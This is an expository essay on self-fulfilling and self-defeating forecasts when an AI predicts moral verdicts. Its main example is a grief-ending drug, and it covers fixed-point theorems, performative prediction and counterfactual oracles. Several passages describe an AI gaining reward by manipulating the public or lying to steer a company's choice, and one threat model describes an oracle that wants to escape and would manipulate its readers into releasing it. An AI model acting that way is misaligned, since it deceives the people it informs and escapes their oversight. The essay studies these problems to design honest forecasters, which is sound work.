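# Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts when an AI predicts moral verdicts and acts on them

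## How a forecast of a moral verdict can change the verdict

A forecast of a moral verdict is a prediction of how people will judge something, for example that most people in a country will call a new medical treatment acceptable. Such forecasts are especially useful to an AI that invents things nobody has considered before, because it has no existing opinions to look up. But hearing a forecast, or living with the results of someone acting on it, can lead people to judge differently than they otherwise would have.

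Suppose an AI has designed a drug that ends grief within a week, and nobody has taken it yet. The drug is an *option*, meaning something people could do or permit that was not available before. A *verdict* is the moral judgment that a person or a public reaches on an option. The *baseline verdict* is the one people would reach if nobody announced a forecast or acted on one. In this case, the baseline is that 45% of people would call the drug acceptable if they learned about it. Assume that the AI has worked out this figure correctly.

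### Three routes from the forecast to the verdict

The most obvious way a forecast can change the verdict is by being published. Suppose people vaguely assume that about 55% of their fellow citizens would accept the drug, and some of them lean towards whatever they think the common view is. The AI announces 45%, which is accurate at the time. Because this is lower than people had assumed, some of the waverers stop approving, and approval settles at 40%, making the forecast wrong.

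The AI can also influence the verdict by acting on its forecast without disclosing it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a recommendation model that predicts a visitor will like a video. The platform displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it, even though the visitor never sees the prediction. With the grief drug, the AI might decide that 45% is close enough and build it. A year later, people would judge the drug after watching their neighbours take it. Or the AI might treat anything under half as a no and withhold the drug. Then nobody would get that experience, and the figure might stay low partly because the AI relied on it. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, counts such actions as ways of expressing a prediction. A school that puts a new child in the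 reading group for poor performers expresses the prediction that the child will perform poorly, at least to anyone who knows what the group is for.

Finally, the AI can change the option until the forecast is favorable. It might slow the drug down so that grief fades over three months, or keep the drug the same and describe it as a treatment for prolonged distress. If 60% of people would accept the new version, the AI can correctly forecast 60%. But nobody has changed their mind about the original drug, because people are judging either a different drug or the same drug under a description the AI chose to get that answer.

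### Forecasts that make themselves true or false

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a prediction's causal influence on its target *performativity*, so a forecast that affects what it forecasts is a *performative forecast*. For announced forecasts, they describe this influence with a *response function*, R. If the AI announces the figure p, the verdict that follows is R(p). Suppose that for the grief drug R(p) = 17.5 + p/2, with p and R(p) in per cent, so that each ten-point increase in the announced figure raises approval by five points.

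| Figure the AI announces | Approval that follows |
| --- | --- |
| none | 45% |
| 35% | 35% |
| 45% | 40% |
| 55% | 45% |
| 65% | 50% |

When no forecast is announced, people go on assuming that 55% of others approve, so the row for no announcement matches the row for 55%. Announcing 0% would instead lower approval to 17.5% under this rule.

A *self-fulfilling forecast* helps to make itself true. The 35% in the table is ten points off the baseline, but it becomes correct because the AI announced it. The 45% is a *self-defeating forecast*, one that helps to make itself false. Announcing a forecast that exactly matches the baseline can't make it more accurate, because any resulting change in people's verdicts moves them away from the forecast.

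The classic self-fulfilling case is a bank run. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) imagines a flourishing bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that it is insolvent, some depositors queue to withdraw their savings, and the queue alarms others until the bank really is insolvent. By Merton's definition, the belief must be false at first and must produce the behaviour that makes it true. The essay was mainly about race, and in its central example the belief took effect through what the believers did more than through its being announced. White trade unionists believed that Black workers were strikebreakers by nature and kept them out of the unions. Shut out of most other jobs, thousands of Black workers then took work from employers whose staff were on strike, which seemed to confirm the belief. As evidence that the exclusion led to the strikebreaking, Merton noted that Black strikebreakers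 virtually disappeared from industries where the unions had begun to admit Black members.

Traffic forecasts tend to be self-defeating. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that if a navigation service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up. By the same logic, a forecast of a jam can empty the road. Merton mentioned this type of forecast only in a footnote, where he called it a "suicidal prophecy".

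The bank and road examples differ in how people respond to what they expect of each other. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) models a population of "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Trackers cause bank runs, while hermits cause traffic jams. A public judging the grief drug presumably contains both, and the slope of R depends on their proportions.

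Merton's requirement that the forecast be false at first is too narrow for some purposes. If the AI announces only that fewer than half of people will accept the drug, the forecast was already true, and announcing it makes it more likely to stay true. Kopec's definition covers such cases because it uses probabilities. A prediction is weakly self-fulfilling if spreading it raises the chance of the predicted event, and weakly self-frustrating if spreading it lowers that chance. In Kopec's example, Smith leads Jones by nine votes and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin, so Jones can win only if all ten coins land in Jones's favor, a chance of about one in a thousand. An analyst then predicts on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for Jones. Now Smith can win only if all ten coins land in Smith's favor. Smith could still win, but it would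 be odd to deny that the forecast was self-fulfilling.

### Where the problem comes from

The worry that a forecast can change its own outcome predates Merton's name for it. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in a postdoctoral thesis that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell the argument, any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that would alter the predicted outcome. Morgenstern thought this was true of predictions about the social world generally, but not of predictions about nature. Merton made the same distinction, using the example that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit.

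Popper (1957), in *Science*, used a broader term, the "Oedipus effect", for the influence of a theory, expectation or prediction on the event that it predicts or describes. In the myth, an oracle's prediction set off the events that led Oedipus to kill his father. Under Popper's definition, the influence can make the prediction more or less likely to come true. His immediate target was psychoanalysts, who cited their patients' responses as confirmation of their theories. He asked how much the analysts' own expectations had shaped those responses.

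Merton had made much the same complaint about prophets in general, who cite the course of events as proof that they were right from the beginning. Kopec calculates how strong such evidence is. Suppose three voters, A, B and C, each toss a coin to choose between candidates X and Y. An analyst hypothesizes that A will vote for X, and so predicts that X will win. If the analyst keeps quiet, X wins with probability 3/4 when the hypothesis is true and 1/4 when it is false. An X victory is therefore three times as likely if the hypothesis is true, which makes it fairly good evidence. But suppose the analyst announces the prediction over a loudspeaker, and this causes B to vote for X. X then wins for certain if the hypothesis is true and with probability 1/2 if it is false, so the ratio falls from three to two. Other reactions to the announcement can raise the ratio to four or lower it to 3/4, and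 at 3/4 X's victory is evidence against the hypothesis. If the announcement is enough by itself to bring about the predicted event, the ratio is exactly one, and the prediction's success is no evidence at all. An AI could likewise earn an excellent record of announced moral forecasts either by understanding people or by influencing them, and an observer could not tell which from the record alone.

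The usual tools for grading forecasters do not settle this either. A *scoring rule* is a formula for grading a stated probability against what happened. One example is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The Brier score is *proper*, which means that a forecaster with no influence on the outcome gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes. Suppose the AI is asked privately for the chance that a randomly chosen person will call the grief drug acceptable, and it believes the chance is 0.45. Answering 0.45 gives an expected score of 0.2475, while answering 0.60 gives a worse one, 0.27. This guarantee no longer holds if the AI publishes its answer, because the answer can then influence the outcome.

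### Why moral verdicts are a special case

So far the grief drug could have been a bank or a road. Two things set moral verdicts apart.

One way a forecast can change a verdict is through people's use of each other's judgments. Somebody unsure about the drug may take wide acceptance as *evidence* that it is all right. Others may feel *pressure* to agree, because dissenting from a settled view can hurt their social standing. *Deviant but desirable* recounts a similar distinction that the psychologist Leon Festinger drew in 1950. He argued that groups push towards uniformity partly because people need others' agreement to validate their opinions, and partly because groups often need consensus to reach their goals. A third reaction is *provocation*. A widow who thinks that mourning is owed to the dead may hold that view more firmly after hearing that 65% of people accept the drug. Experiments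 have found people both moving towards a majority view and hardening against it.

The first of these reactions may not be sensible. Deferring to experts is normal in many fields but looks suspicious in morality. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains this difference by likening moral deference to deferring to an epistemic peer, roughly someone no better placed to judge than oneself. If that is right, what other people would say about the drug should often count for less than what geologists say about a rock. A figure that sums up millions of people's judgments might deserve more weight than one peer's judgment, but only if those people judged somewhat independently, and a published forecast makes that less likely.

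The other difference is that no later measurement, independent of opinion, shows who was right. In Merton's story, an auditor could have checked the bank's books on Tuesday and found it solvent, so we know that the rumour was false and the collapse regrettable. A traffic engineer can time the journeys. In the drug case, a survey can test the forecast by showing that approval was 45% before the announcement and 40% after it, but it can't show whether the public judged better before or after. It helps somewhat to see how people who take the drug fare, since later regret or neglect of their children would count against taking it. But someone still has to judge whether a calm week after a death is a good outcome, which is much of what people disagreed about in the first place.

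This also makes the error harder for the people involved to notice. Biggs (2009) argues in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* that in a true self-fulfilling prophecy, at least some participants do not see that their belief helped to create the reality, and assume that the belief was true all along. Depositors can in principle discover their mistake by checking the bank's old accounts, but people who came round to the grief drug after hearing that others would accept it have no such record to check, and may simply feel that they have thought about it more.

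### Four things "neutral" might mean

An AI's developers might say that its forecast of the verdict on the drug is neutral because it only describes what people think. "Neutral" could mean several things here, and the table for the drug shows that a forecast can be neutral in one sense but not in another.

A neutral forecast could mean one that is still true after it is announced. Here only 35% qualifies, because announcing 35% produces a result of 35%, or R(35) = 35. A theorem from the 1950s guarantees that at least one such figure exists whenever the response has no sudden jumps. But people who hear the 35% forecast end up ten points less favourable to the drug than if no forecast had been announced, so a forecast can be neutral in this sense and still change many people's verdicts.

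Or they could mean that the AI forecasts the verdict people would reach if they never heard the forecast. The right figure is then 45%, but announcing it lowers approval to 40%, and a reporter who commissions a poll the following week will conclude that the AI was wrong.

A weaker requirement allows the forecast to shift opinion, as a thermometer slightly warms or cools the water it measures, provided the AI does not choose among possible shifts. If the public responds as in the table, only one figure stays true once published, so an AI that must publish such a figure has no choice to make. If people were more eager to follow the crowd, either of two forecasts, say 20% and 80%, might come true once announced. The AI could not then use its accuracy to show that it hadn't decided the matter, because either forecast would have been accurate.

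In the strictest sense, the forecast has no influence at all. Announcing 55% comes close, since total approval stays at 45%, but the announcement is false and repeats people's mistaken guess about each other. Otherwise, the AI has to keep the forecast where nobody will read it and decide whether to build the drug, and how to describe it, as though it had never made the forecast.

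## The view that a forecast can allow for its own effect

When the AI announced 45% in the earlier example, approval settled at 40%. The AI could correct its forecast to 40%, but people would react to that figure too, and approval would drop to 37.5%. Each correction would change approval again, so the forecast would need another. Morgenstern's doubts about economic forecasting came from this regress.

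*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) studied forecasts of prices, and a paper by the economist Herbert Simon from the same year studied forecasts of elections. Both argued that the forecaster should look for a figure that already includes the public's reaction, rather than revise the forecast after each announcement. At least one such figure exists as long as the response function, which relates the outcome to the published forecast, is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps. So an AI could publish its forecast of a moral verdict, influence people by doing so, and still be right.

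### Why some announced figure must come true

The proof for a single figure starts from the fact that approval of the grief drug must lie between 0% and 100%. Unless a forecast of 0% or 100% turns out to be exactly right, the approval that follows will be above the forecast when the AI announces 0% and below it when the AI announces 100%.

As the announcement rises from 0% to 100%, the gap between the result and the announcement goes from positive to negative. Because the response is continuous, the intermediate value theorem implies that the gap is zero at some point, where the result equals the announcement. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate Simon's version with a drawing, in which nobody can draw a line from the left side of a square to the right side without crossing the diagonal or lifting the pencil. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same conclusion for several connected forecasts,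 such as the verdicts on the drug in twenty countries that watch each other.

If the AI knows the response function, it can easily find the self-consistent forecast, the one that is still correct after it is announced. Suppose that people who hear no forecast assume opinion is evenly split, and that the baseline is still 45%. In a public that leans towards the majority, the response to a forecast p might be R(p) = 0.25 + 0.4p, with percentages written as fractions. Announcing 45% then produces 43%. Solving p = 0.25 + 0.4p gives a self-consistent forecast of about 41.7%.

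Simon also considered voters who rally to the underdog. Such a public might follow the rule R(p) = 0.65 − 0.4p. Announcing 45% now produces 47%, because some people warm to the drug when they hear that most others reject it. The self-consistent forecast is about 46.4%.

In both cases the AI could also have found the accurate forecast by trial and error. If it starts at 45% and keeps announcing the latest result, its forecast moves to 43%, 42.2% and 41.9% with the bandwagon public, and to 47%, 46.2% and 46.5% with the contrarian public. The philosopher Roger Buck thought that the theorem relied on this kind of convergence. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani replied that he had misunderstood it. A more contrarian public shows why they were right. If R(p) = 1 − p, announcing 45% produces 55%, announcing 55% produces 45%, and so on forever. But 50% would have come true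 if the AI had announced it at the start.

### What the forecaster has to know

By the theorem, a correct figure exists, but the AI still has to find it. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, explains why Grunberg and Modigliani did not see this as a further obstacle. They reasoned that anyone who can make a correct private forecast, one that nobody else hears, must already know how people form expectations and act on them. The same knowledge should reveal how people would react to an announcement. They concluded that the main difficulties of social forecasting are those of private forecasting.

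This is difficult because, as Palacio-Vera points out, the correct figure depends on how far people believe the announcement. If only half of the bandwagon public takes notice of the AI, and the other half stays at 45%, the self-consistent forecast is 43.75%. An AI that assumed everyone would take notice would announce 41.7%, and approval would settle at about 43.3%. That error is small, but small errors can matter more when they feed into later decisions. Palacio-Vera cites a 1964 model by Rothschild of a farm market in which forecasts affect prices over time. The price swings less and less until it settles if forecasts are perfect, but it never reaches equilibrium if they are imperfect.

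In Palacio-Vera's own model, people can revise their expectations after those expectations turn out to be wrong. If the population contains a significant share of contrarian "hermits", a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how far people believe it. But if everyone is a crowd-following "tracker", a forecaster whom everyone fully believes can make a correct public forecast even where a correct private one is impossible. This result is uncomfortable for moral forecasting, because an AI that such a public fully believed could correctly forecast its verdict on the drug without understanding how people think about grief.

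### When no figure comes true

The proof fails if a small change in the forecast can make the response jump. Suppose that announcing 50% approval or more alarms the drug's opponents, who campaign hard and bring approval down to 40%. Announcing anything lower alarms its supporters instead, and their campaign lifts approval to 60%. Every announcement is then wrong, and the smallest error the AI can achieve is ten points, by announcing exactly 50%.

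Harel argues that jumps are common enough that forecasters have to check for them case by case. One of his examples, from Henshel, is that shops charge $39.99 because they expect sales to drop suddenly at $40. It is less clear how often moral verdicts jump like this. One person may well switch sides at a particular figure, but if different people switch at different figures, the total changes gradually. A large jump requires many people to react at the same point. The 50% mark is the obvious candidate, since newspapers would report 51% as "most people accept the drug" and 49% as "most people don't".

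A more basic objection is that approval is never continuous. In 1982 Aubert argued that Simon had no right to treat vote shares as continuous variables, because voters come in whole numbers. In Harel's example of a town with ten voters, a candidate can get 60% or 70% but never 62.4%. Øfsti and Østerberg added, also in 1982, that people hear forecasts as round numbers, so 42.8752% and 43% have the same effect on them. Simon was still writing about the question in 1997, in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction*. In a 1998 letter to a newspaper, Barrow insisted that Brouwer's theorem cannot apply to discrete things like choices. The reviewer Steven Durlauf had already written that this objection "completely misses the point" about self-consistent prediction.

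Aubert was right that the theorem does not guarantee an exact solution for real voters. If the AI can announce only whole percentages, the contrarian public above has no exact solution. Announcing 46% produces 46.6%, which rounds to 47%, and announcing 47% produces 46.2%, which rounds to 46%. Both forecasts are wrong by less than a point, which is good enough for most purposes. With millions of people and a smooth underlying response, counting in whole people makes even less difference. It would matter if the AI had to say which side would win a very close vote, because a single person could then make the forecast false. The jump at 50% is a much bigger problem, and a larger population does not reduce it.

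Harel also describes cases where the AI has no response function to work out, because people react creatively. In his example, a physicist correctly calculates that an asteroid will hit Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer hears the forecast and invents a technology that can. Harel concedes that creativity makes forecasting difficult even when nobody publishes a forecast, but the engineer would hardly have invented the defence without hearing this one. Similarly, a forecast that most people will soon accept the grief drug might lead somebody to found a movement that revives long public mourning, and nothing in the AI's data would show how many people would join. Some people may also try to prove the forecast wrong, which Harel calls "vicious" reactivity, and they can deliberately break the theorem's assumptions.

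*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) continued Grunberg and Modigliani's research with a model of an economy under uncertainty. Its main result is that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. This result about markets may not carry over to moral verdicts. If it does, it counts against this view, because an AI forecasting the verdict on the drug would presumably use everything it could find, from opinion polls to what bereaved people write online.

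### When several figures come true

A continuous response can also have more than one self-consistent forecast if approval rises steeply enough with the forecast around the middle of the scale. An example is R(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), where a tenth of people approve regardless of the forecast, a tenth never approve, and the rest become more likely to side with the predicted majority as that majority grows. The self-consistent forecasts are about 11%, 50% and 89%.

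Suppose the AI does not know this rule, so it announces a figure, measures approval and then announces the level it measured. The table shows what happens from two starting points.

| Announcement | Starting at 45% | Starting at 55% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 45% | 55% |
| 2nd | 42% | 58% |
| 3rd | 38% | 62% |
| 4th | 31% | 69% |
| 5th | 24% | 76% |
| 6th | 17% | 83% |
| 7th | 13% | 87% |
| 8th | 12% | 88% |
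| 9th | 11% | 89% |

A ten-point difference in the first announcement becomes a difference of 78 points. The AI never does anything that looks dishonest, since each new figure is the latest measurement. The 50% solution is also correct, but the AI would have to announce exactly 50%. Near 50%, a one-point change in the announcement moves approval by about 1.6 points, so a small error grows with each round. Near 11% and 89%, a one-point change moves approval by only a quarter of a point, so errors shrink.

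### Retraining as repeated announcement

The same loop arises whenever developers retrain a machine learning system on data that the system has influenced. Perdomo and colleagues gave a general theory of this in 2020. They considered a model that makes predictions about many individuals, with adjustable numbers, or parameters, written θ. The *distribution map*, D(θ), gives the data that the developer would collect after deploying the model with those parameters. For a bank that predicts who will default on a loan, D(θ) would reflect both the extra defaults that high interest rates cause and the changes applicants make to their finances to look creditworthy.

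A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would make smaller errors on the data that this model's deployment produces, so developers who retrain it on those data have no reason to change it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, where nothing people hear challenges what they believe. A model is *performatively optimal* if it makes the smallest errors when each model is judged on the data that its own deployment would produce.

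The difference shows up even when the "model" is a single announced figure. Suppose we use the Brier score, where lower is better, to grade the AI's figure for the bandwagon public against each person's yes or no. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* shows that, under scoring rules like this one, a forecast is stable exactly when it is self-consistent. The stable forecast is therefore 41.7%, with an expected score of 0.243. But announcing 25% would push approval down to 35% and earn an expected score of 0.2375, the best available. Although this forecast is ten points out, it leaves people more united against the drug, so their individual answers are easier to predict. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases like this, even when the forecast has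 only a weak effect and only one forecast is self-consistent.

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon did not need this distinction because they assumed that a perfect forecast was possible, and no other forecast can be more accurate than a perfect one. If the AI's grade depended only on getting the overall percentage right, 41.7% would be both stable and optimal.

Perdomo and colleagues also proved that repeated retraining leads to one stable model, regardless of where it starts, when ε < γ/β. The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the parameters. The number γ is a minimum for how sharply the penalty for errors curves upwards, which ensures that any fixed set of data has one best model. The number β limits how quickly the slope of that penalty can change when the parameters or the data change. Under this condition, each round of retraining multiplies the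 distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

For an AI that announces one figure and is scored by squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1, where ε is the steepest slope of R. This means retraining is sure to settle down if people's verdicts move by less than the forecast does. The first two publics have slopes of 0.4 and −0.4, so each new announcement is 0.4 times as far from the solution as the last. The public with three solutions reaches a slope of 1.6, so the guarantee does not apply.

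*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how the field has developed since 2020, classifies problems by how much the developer knows about the distribution map. If the developer can simulate people's reactions well, it can retrain the model inside the simulation, and the AI could find 41.7% without announcing anything along the way. Otherwise it has to learn from real deployments. Developers can check that a model is stable using data from that model alone, but to confirm that it is optimal they have to compare it with every alternative. For the grief drug, this could mean announcing many different figures to real people to see how they react.

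Kehrenberg and colleagues also note that the basic theory assumes people respond to each model as if it were the first. The table above relies on the same assumption, which is doubtful for moral verdicts. Somebody who turned against the drug after the third announcement may have argued about it with family since then, and won't necessarily change their mind again when the figure rises. In 2022, Brown and colleagues extended the theory to cases where earlier deployments have lasting effects and, according to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, showed that retraining still converges under a suitably modified limit on sensitivity.

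The other survey, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), reviews 84 works and focuses more on how predictions affect people. It describes a disagreement about whether developers should try to cancel out a prediction's influence at all. On what the philosopher Khosrowi calls the "mitigation" view, developers should model people's responses and adjust for them, much as Grunberg and Modigliani proposed. On the "appraisal" view, the influence may be good. Khosrowi finds neither view satisfactory, because mitigation can lose real benefits and appraisal can let developers' values shape a model until people have less reason to trust it.

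### A correct forecast of a bad verdict

Two hospital examples from Fybish and Susnjak show why it isn't enough for a forecast to come true. One model predicts that a patient will probably die, so doctors withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient dies. Another model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, so staff arrange extra care and the patient stays well. If we judge the models by whether their forecasts hold once people act on them, the first succeeded and the second failed, though nearly everyone would prefer the second.

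With the grief drug, neither result is so obviously better. In the bandwagon public, the self-consistent forecast leaves approval about three points below the baseline, and the theorem gives no reason to think that the people who changed their minds are now better or worse judges of the drug.

The public with three solutions is worse off, because an AI that knows the response function can choose which one comes true. It could choose the solution closest to the baseline, but that is 50%, which a small error would undo, and self-consistency gives no reason to prefer the closest one. A company that wanted to sell the drug could have its AI announce 89%, and every later poll would confirm that the forecast was accurate.

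## The view that an AI should forecast what people would judge without the forecast

The company could pick a convenient figure because its AI only had to announce one that would come true. Its developers could instead ask it to forecast the baseline verdict, which stays at 45% however many self-consistent forecasts there are. This would be a *counterfactual forecast*, a forecast of what would happen if nobody ever saw or used it.

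An AI asked what people would judge without its forecast may still not answer honestly, because even a proper scoring rule can stop rewarding honesty once the forecast changes people's opinions. So developers need to grade the AI against the judgments of people who haven't heard its forecast.

### Grading the AI only when nobody hears it

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, worked out how to do this for an *oracle*, an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. They assumed the worst about it: that it is extremely intelligent, that it wants to escape, and that at least one possible answer would lead its users to release it. Their *counterfactual oracle* works as follows:

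1. A user asks about some quantity F that can later be measured, and the oracle produces an answer, o.
2. With some small probability, a random draw triggers an erasure.
3. After an erasure, no human ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the true value of F, compares it with o and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down immediately with a reward of zero. Only then do people read the answer and use it.

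The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if the answer is erased unread and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule. The oracle cannot gain reward by manipulating readers, because it gets none when anyone reads its answer. Its best strategy is to state the value of F it expects if nobody reads the answer.

This relies on an independence condition, E[F | erasure, o] = E[F | erasure], where E[...] means the expected value. Once the answer o is erased, the outcome F must be the same on average whatever the answer was. The condition fails if an engineer reads the answer in a log file and mentions it to a journalist. The choice of which forecasts to erase must also be random. If a company never erased forecasts about the products it most wanted to sell, its AI would never train on those forecasts.

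Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a public prediction, each company earned a fixed profit between 0 and 25. When the network's prediction was public, the company earned 70% of its fixed profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company with a fixed profit of 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network learned only from rounds in which its prediction was erased, and its error fell to zero in those rounds but not in the public ones. The self-consistent forecast for the company with a fixed profit of 6 was 10.5, which would have come true but is 75% more than the company would have earned without a public prediction.

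Scoring a hidden forecast about the grief drug requires a panel to judge the drug. Suppose the AI invents many products and the developers erase 2% of its forecasts at random. For each erased forecast, a random sample of people reads about the product and judges it without hearing any prediction. If the grief drug's forecast is erased, 45% of the panel will approve of the drug, whatever the AI predicted. With the bandwagon public of the last section, the AI got its best Brier score by publishing 25%. If it predicts 25% now, the panel's verdict doesn't change, and the AI's expected score is 0.2875, which is worse than the 0.2475 for an honest 45%. The AI can't tell in advance which forecasts will be erased, so it has the same reason to be honest about the other 98%.

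Erasure means the developers never get to use the answers they paid panels to check. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the world model the AI uses for planning. The developers can then use the answers, but the forecast is presumably only as accurate as that model.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that needs no erasure. The AI learns from a fixed dataset, and developers never feed the results of its published predictions back into the same training run or use them to choose between versions of the AI, so neither training nor selection rewards it for influencing people. It can still predict what would happen if it issued a given forecast, or none. Its training data record moral claims as statements by particular people, so it could forecast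 what people will say about the grief drug, but the paper does not promise that it will find the moral truth.

They do allow later training runs to include what happened after earlier predictions. Some of the opinions in that data will come from people who heard those predictions, so the baseline could drift from one generation of the AI to the next, even though nobody rewarded the AI for changing people's opinions.

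### Forecasts with a condition attached

A forecast of what people would judge without the forecast is a conditional forecast, such as "If nobody hears a forecast, 45% will approve." Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) study conditional forecasts more generally in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. In their main example, an expert forecasts Covid-19 infections. If the forecast is high, the government imposes social distancing and infections stay low. If it is low, the government does nothing and infections soar. No unconditional forecast can be right, but the expert can correctly say that infections will be high without distancing and low with it, and this stays true whatever the government does.

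It works because the forecast affects infections only through the government's decision. Boeken and colleagues call the outcome Y *forecast-invariant* given a condition A when P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A), where do(F) means issuing forecast F. In other words, once we know A, the forecast makes no further difference to Y. They prove that if we know only which variables influence which, we can be sure that a correct conditional forecast exists exactly when A separates the forecast from the outcome in this way. Roughly, all the forecast's influence on the outcome has to pass through A, and nothing else may influence both A and the outcome.

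This helps in the case where no forecast was self-consistent because every announcement set off a campaign by one side or the other. The AI can say that approval will be 40% if the opponents campaign and 60% if the supporters do. It can also publish the response function, saying that 45% will approve if people believe that 55% of others do, and 40% if they believe that 45% do. But the function stays correct only if publishing it affects people's verdicts solely through what they believe about each other. Someone who resents being described as a follower might react to the function as a whole.

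Even with the right condition, ordinary scoring rules can reward lying. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm, retold here with two drugs. A company will build whichever drug the AI says more people would accept. Actually, 50% would accept drug A and 25% would accept drug B. If the AI reports this, the company builds A, and the AI's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the AI instead reports 20% for A and 25% for B, the company builds B and the score improves to about 0.19, because people mostly agree about B and their verdicts are easier to predict. The false figure for A isn't penalized, since nobody builds A. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule avoids such problems in general. If people respond to every roughly correct forecast by choosing the option that is harder to predict, the AI can even gain by lying about the option they choose.

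One of Boeken and colleagues' two solutions is to reward the AI according to how well the decision turns out for whoever makes it. If the company wants approval, an honest forecast leads to 50% approval and the lie to 25%, so honesty earns the AI a higher reward. Many inaccurate forecasts would also lead the company to build A, so they add a bonus for accuracy. They keep the bonus smaller than the gap between the options, here 25 points, so that the AI never gains by steering the company to B. This solution is awkward for moral verdicts because it rewards the AI for approval. That does no harm as long as the AI can affect approval only through the company's choice, but if the AI also writes the leaflet, it has a reason to make the leaflet persuasive.

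The developers can instead stop rewarding the AI for making people predictable. If a share p of people approve and the AI forecasts f, its expected Brier score is (p − f)² + p(1 − p). The second term depends on how divided people are, and the developers can estimate it from the survey answers and subtract it. With n answers and an observed share p̂, the corrected score is (p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1). In the bandwagon public, publishing 25% now has an expected score of 0.01, while publishing the self-consistent 41.7% has the best possible expected score, zero.

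With the two drugs, however, the correction only ties the honest AI and the lying AI at zero, because each is right about the drug that the company builds. To catch the lie, the company must sometimes build the drug that the forecast counts against. Armstrong and O'Rourke's erasures do the equivalent for the baseline by occasionally making the condition "if nobody hears a forecast" true. Without erasure, that condition would never hold once the AI publishes.

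### What people would want if they knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a much more ambitious counterfactual. A very powerful AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had grown up further together. It should then act where those wishes agree. In the paper's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so his "extrapolated volition" is for box B. Similarly, some of the 55% who reject the grief drug may think that it erases memories of the dead. If it doesn't, the AI should forecast what they would think if they knew that.

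Yudkowsky wanted the AI to go much further than correcting people's mistakes. Ideally, it would approximate the opinion each person would hold after gaining new knowledge, thinking for a year and growing up for another fifty. Nobody can recruit a panel of such people, so the forecast can't be compared with their actual opinions. The essay's closest thing to a check is a possible "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only let the AI proceed or stop it.

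He noticed that the AI would influence what it was forecasting, since its output would be one of the main forces shaping the future. He wrote that he was still working on how to order the calculation to avoid an infinite recursion. Some of his other safeguards also bear on the problem. He thought the AI should not argue with people or even show them its reasoning, because they should develop their own philosophies. It should also watch for "muddle", his term for cases like somebody who wouldn't want a banana if they got one but would complain if they didn't. A public that would reject the grief drug if it existed and demand it if it didn't would be muddled in the same way. If there was too much muddle or unpredictability, a young AI should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing.

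Yudkowsky wanted the AI to work out what counts as "wiser" by starting from people's present standards, extrapolating the people by those standards, letting the extrapolated people revise the standards, and repeating until the answer stopped changing. This resembles the loop of repeated announcements in the last section, and it can have the same problem of several stable endpoints. He accepted that different starting definitions might lead to different endpoints, as long as the result was a good place to live.

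Withholding a forecast stops people from reacting to it, but Yudkowsky's AI would also act, and people would then form their views in a world it had changed. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, rejects simply predicting what people will think in a thousand years, partly because the AI affects the answer. Predicting what they would think without the AI isn't enough either, since people might by then have accidentally "blissed themselves out" while modifying their own brains. The account therefore counts only certain kinds of change as improvements, such as those that come from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better.

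It also includes something like an erasure in one version, where a second group can veto the first group's extrapolated wishes. If the simulated people in the first group worry about the veto, the AI deletes that worry before working out what they want, so that the prospect of a veto can't influence the result. But neither account gives a rule for the order in which a simulated person hears facts and arguments. A widow's verdict on the drug might depend on whether she first hears about parents who could look after their children again or about people who stopped visiting the grave. The AI could then get either verdict from her without telling her anything false.

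### When somebody reads the answer

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that people who consult a forecaster are never in the situation that a counterfactual forecast describes. They know when they ask that they will read the answer, and once they have read it, "assuming I never learn this answer" is false. If the outcome depends on what they believe, the forecast "describes the wrong world". For example, a hospital planning for how many patients will accept the drug should have used 40% instead of the published 45%.

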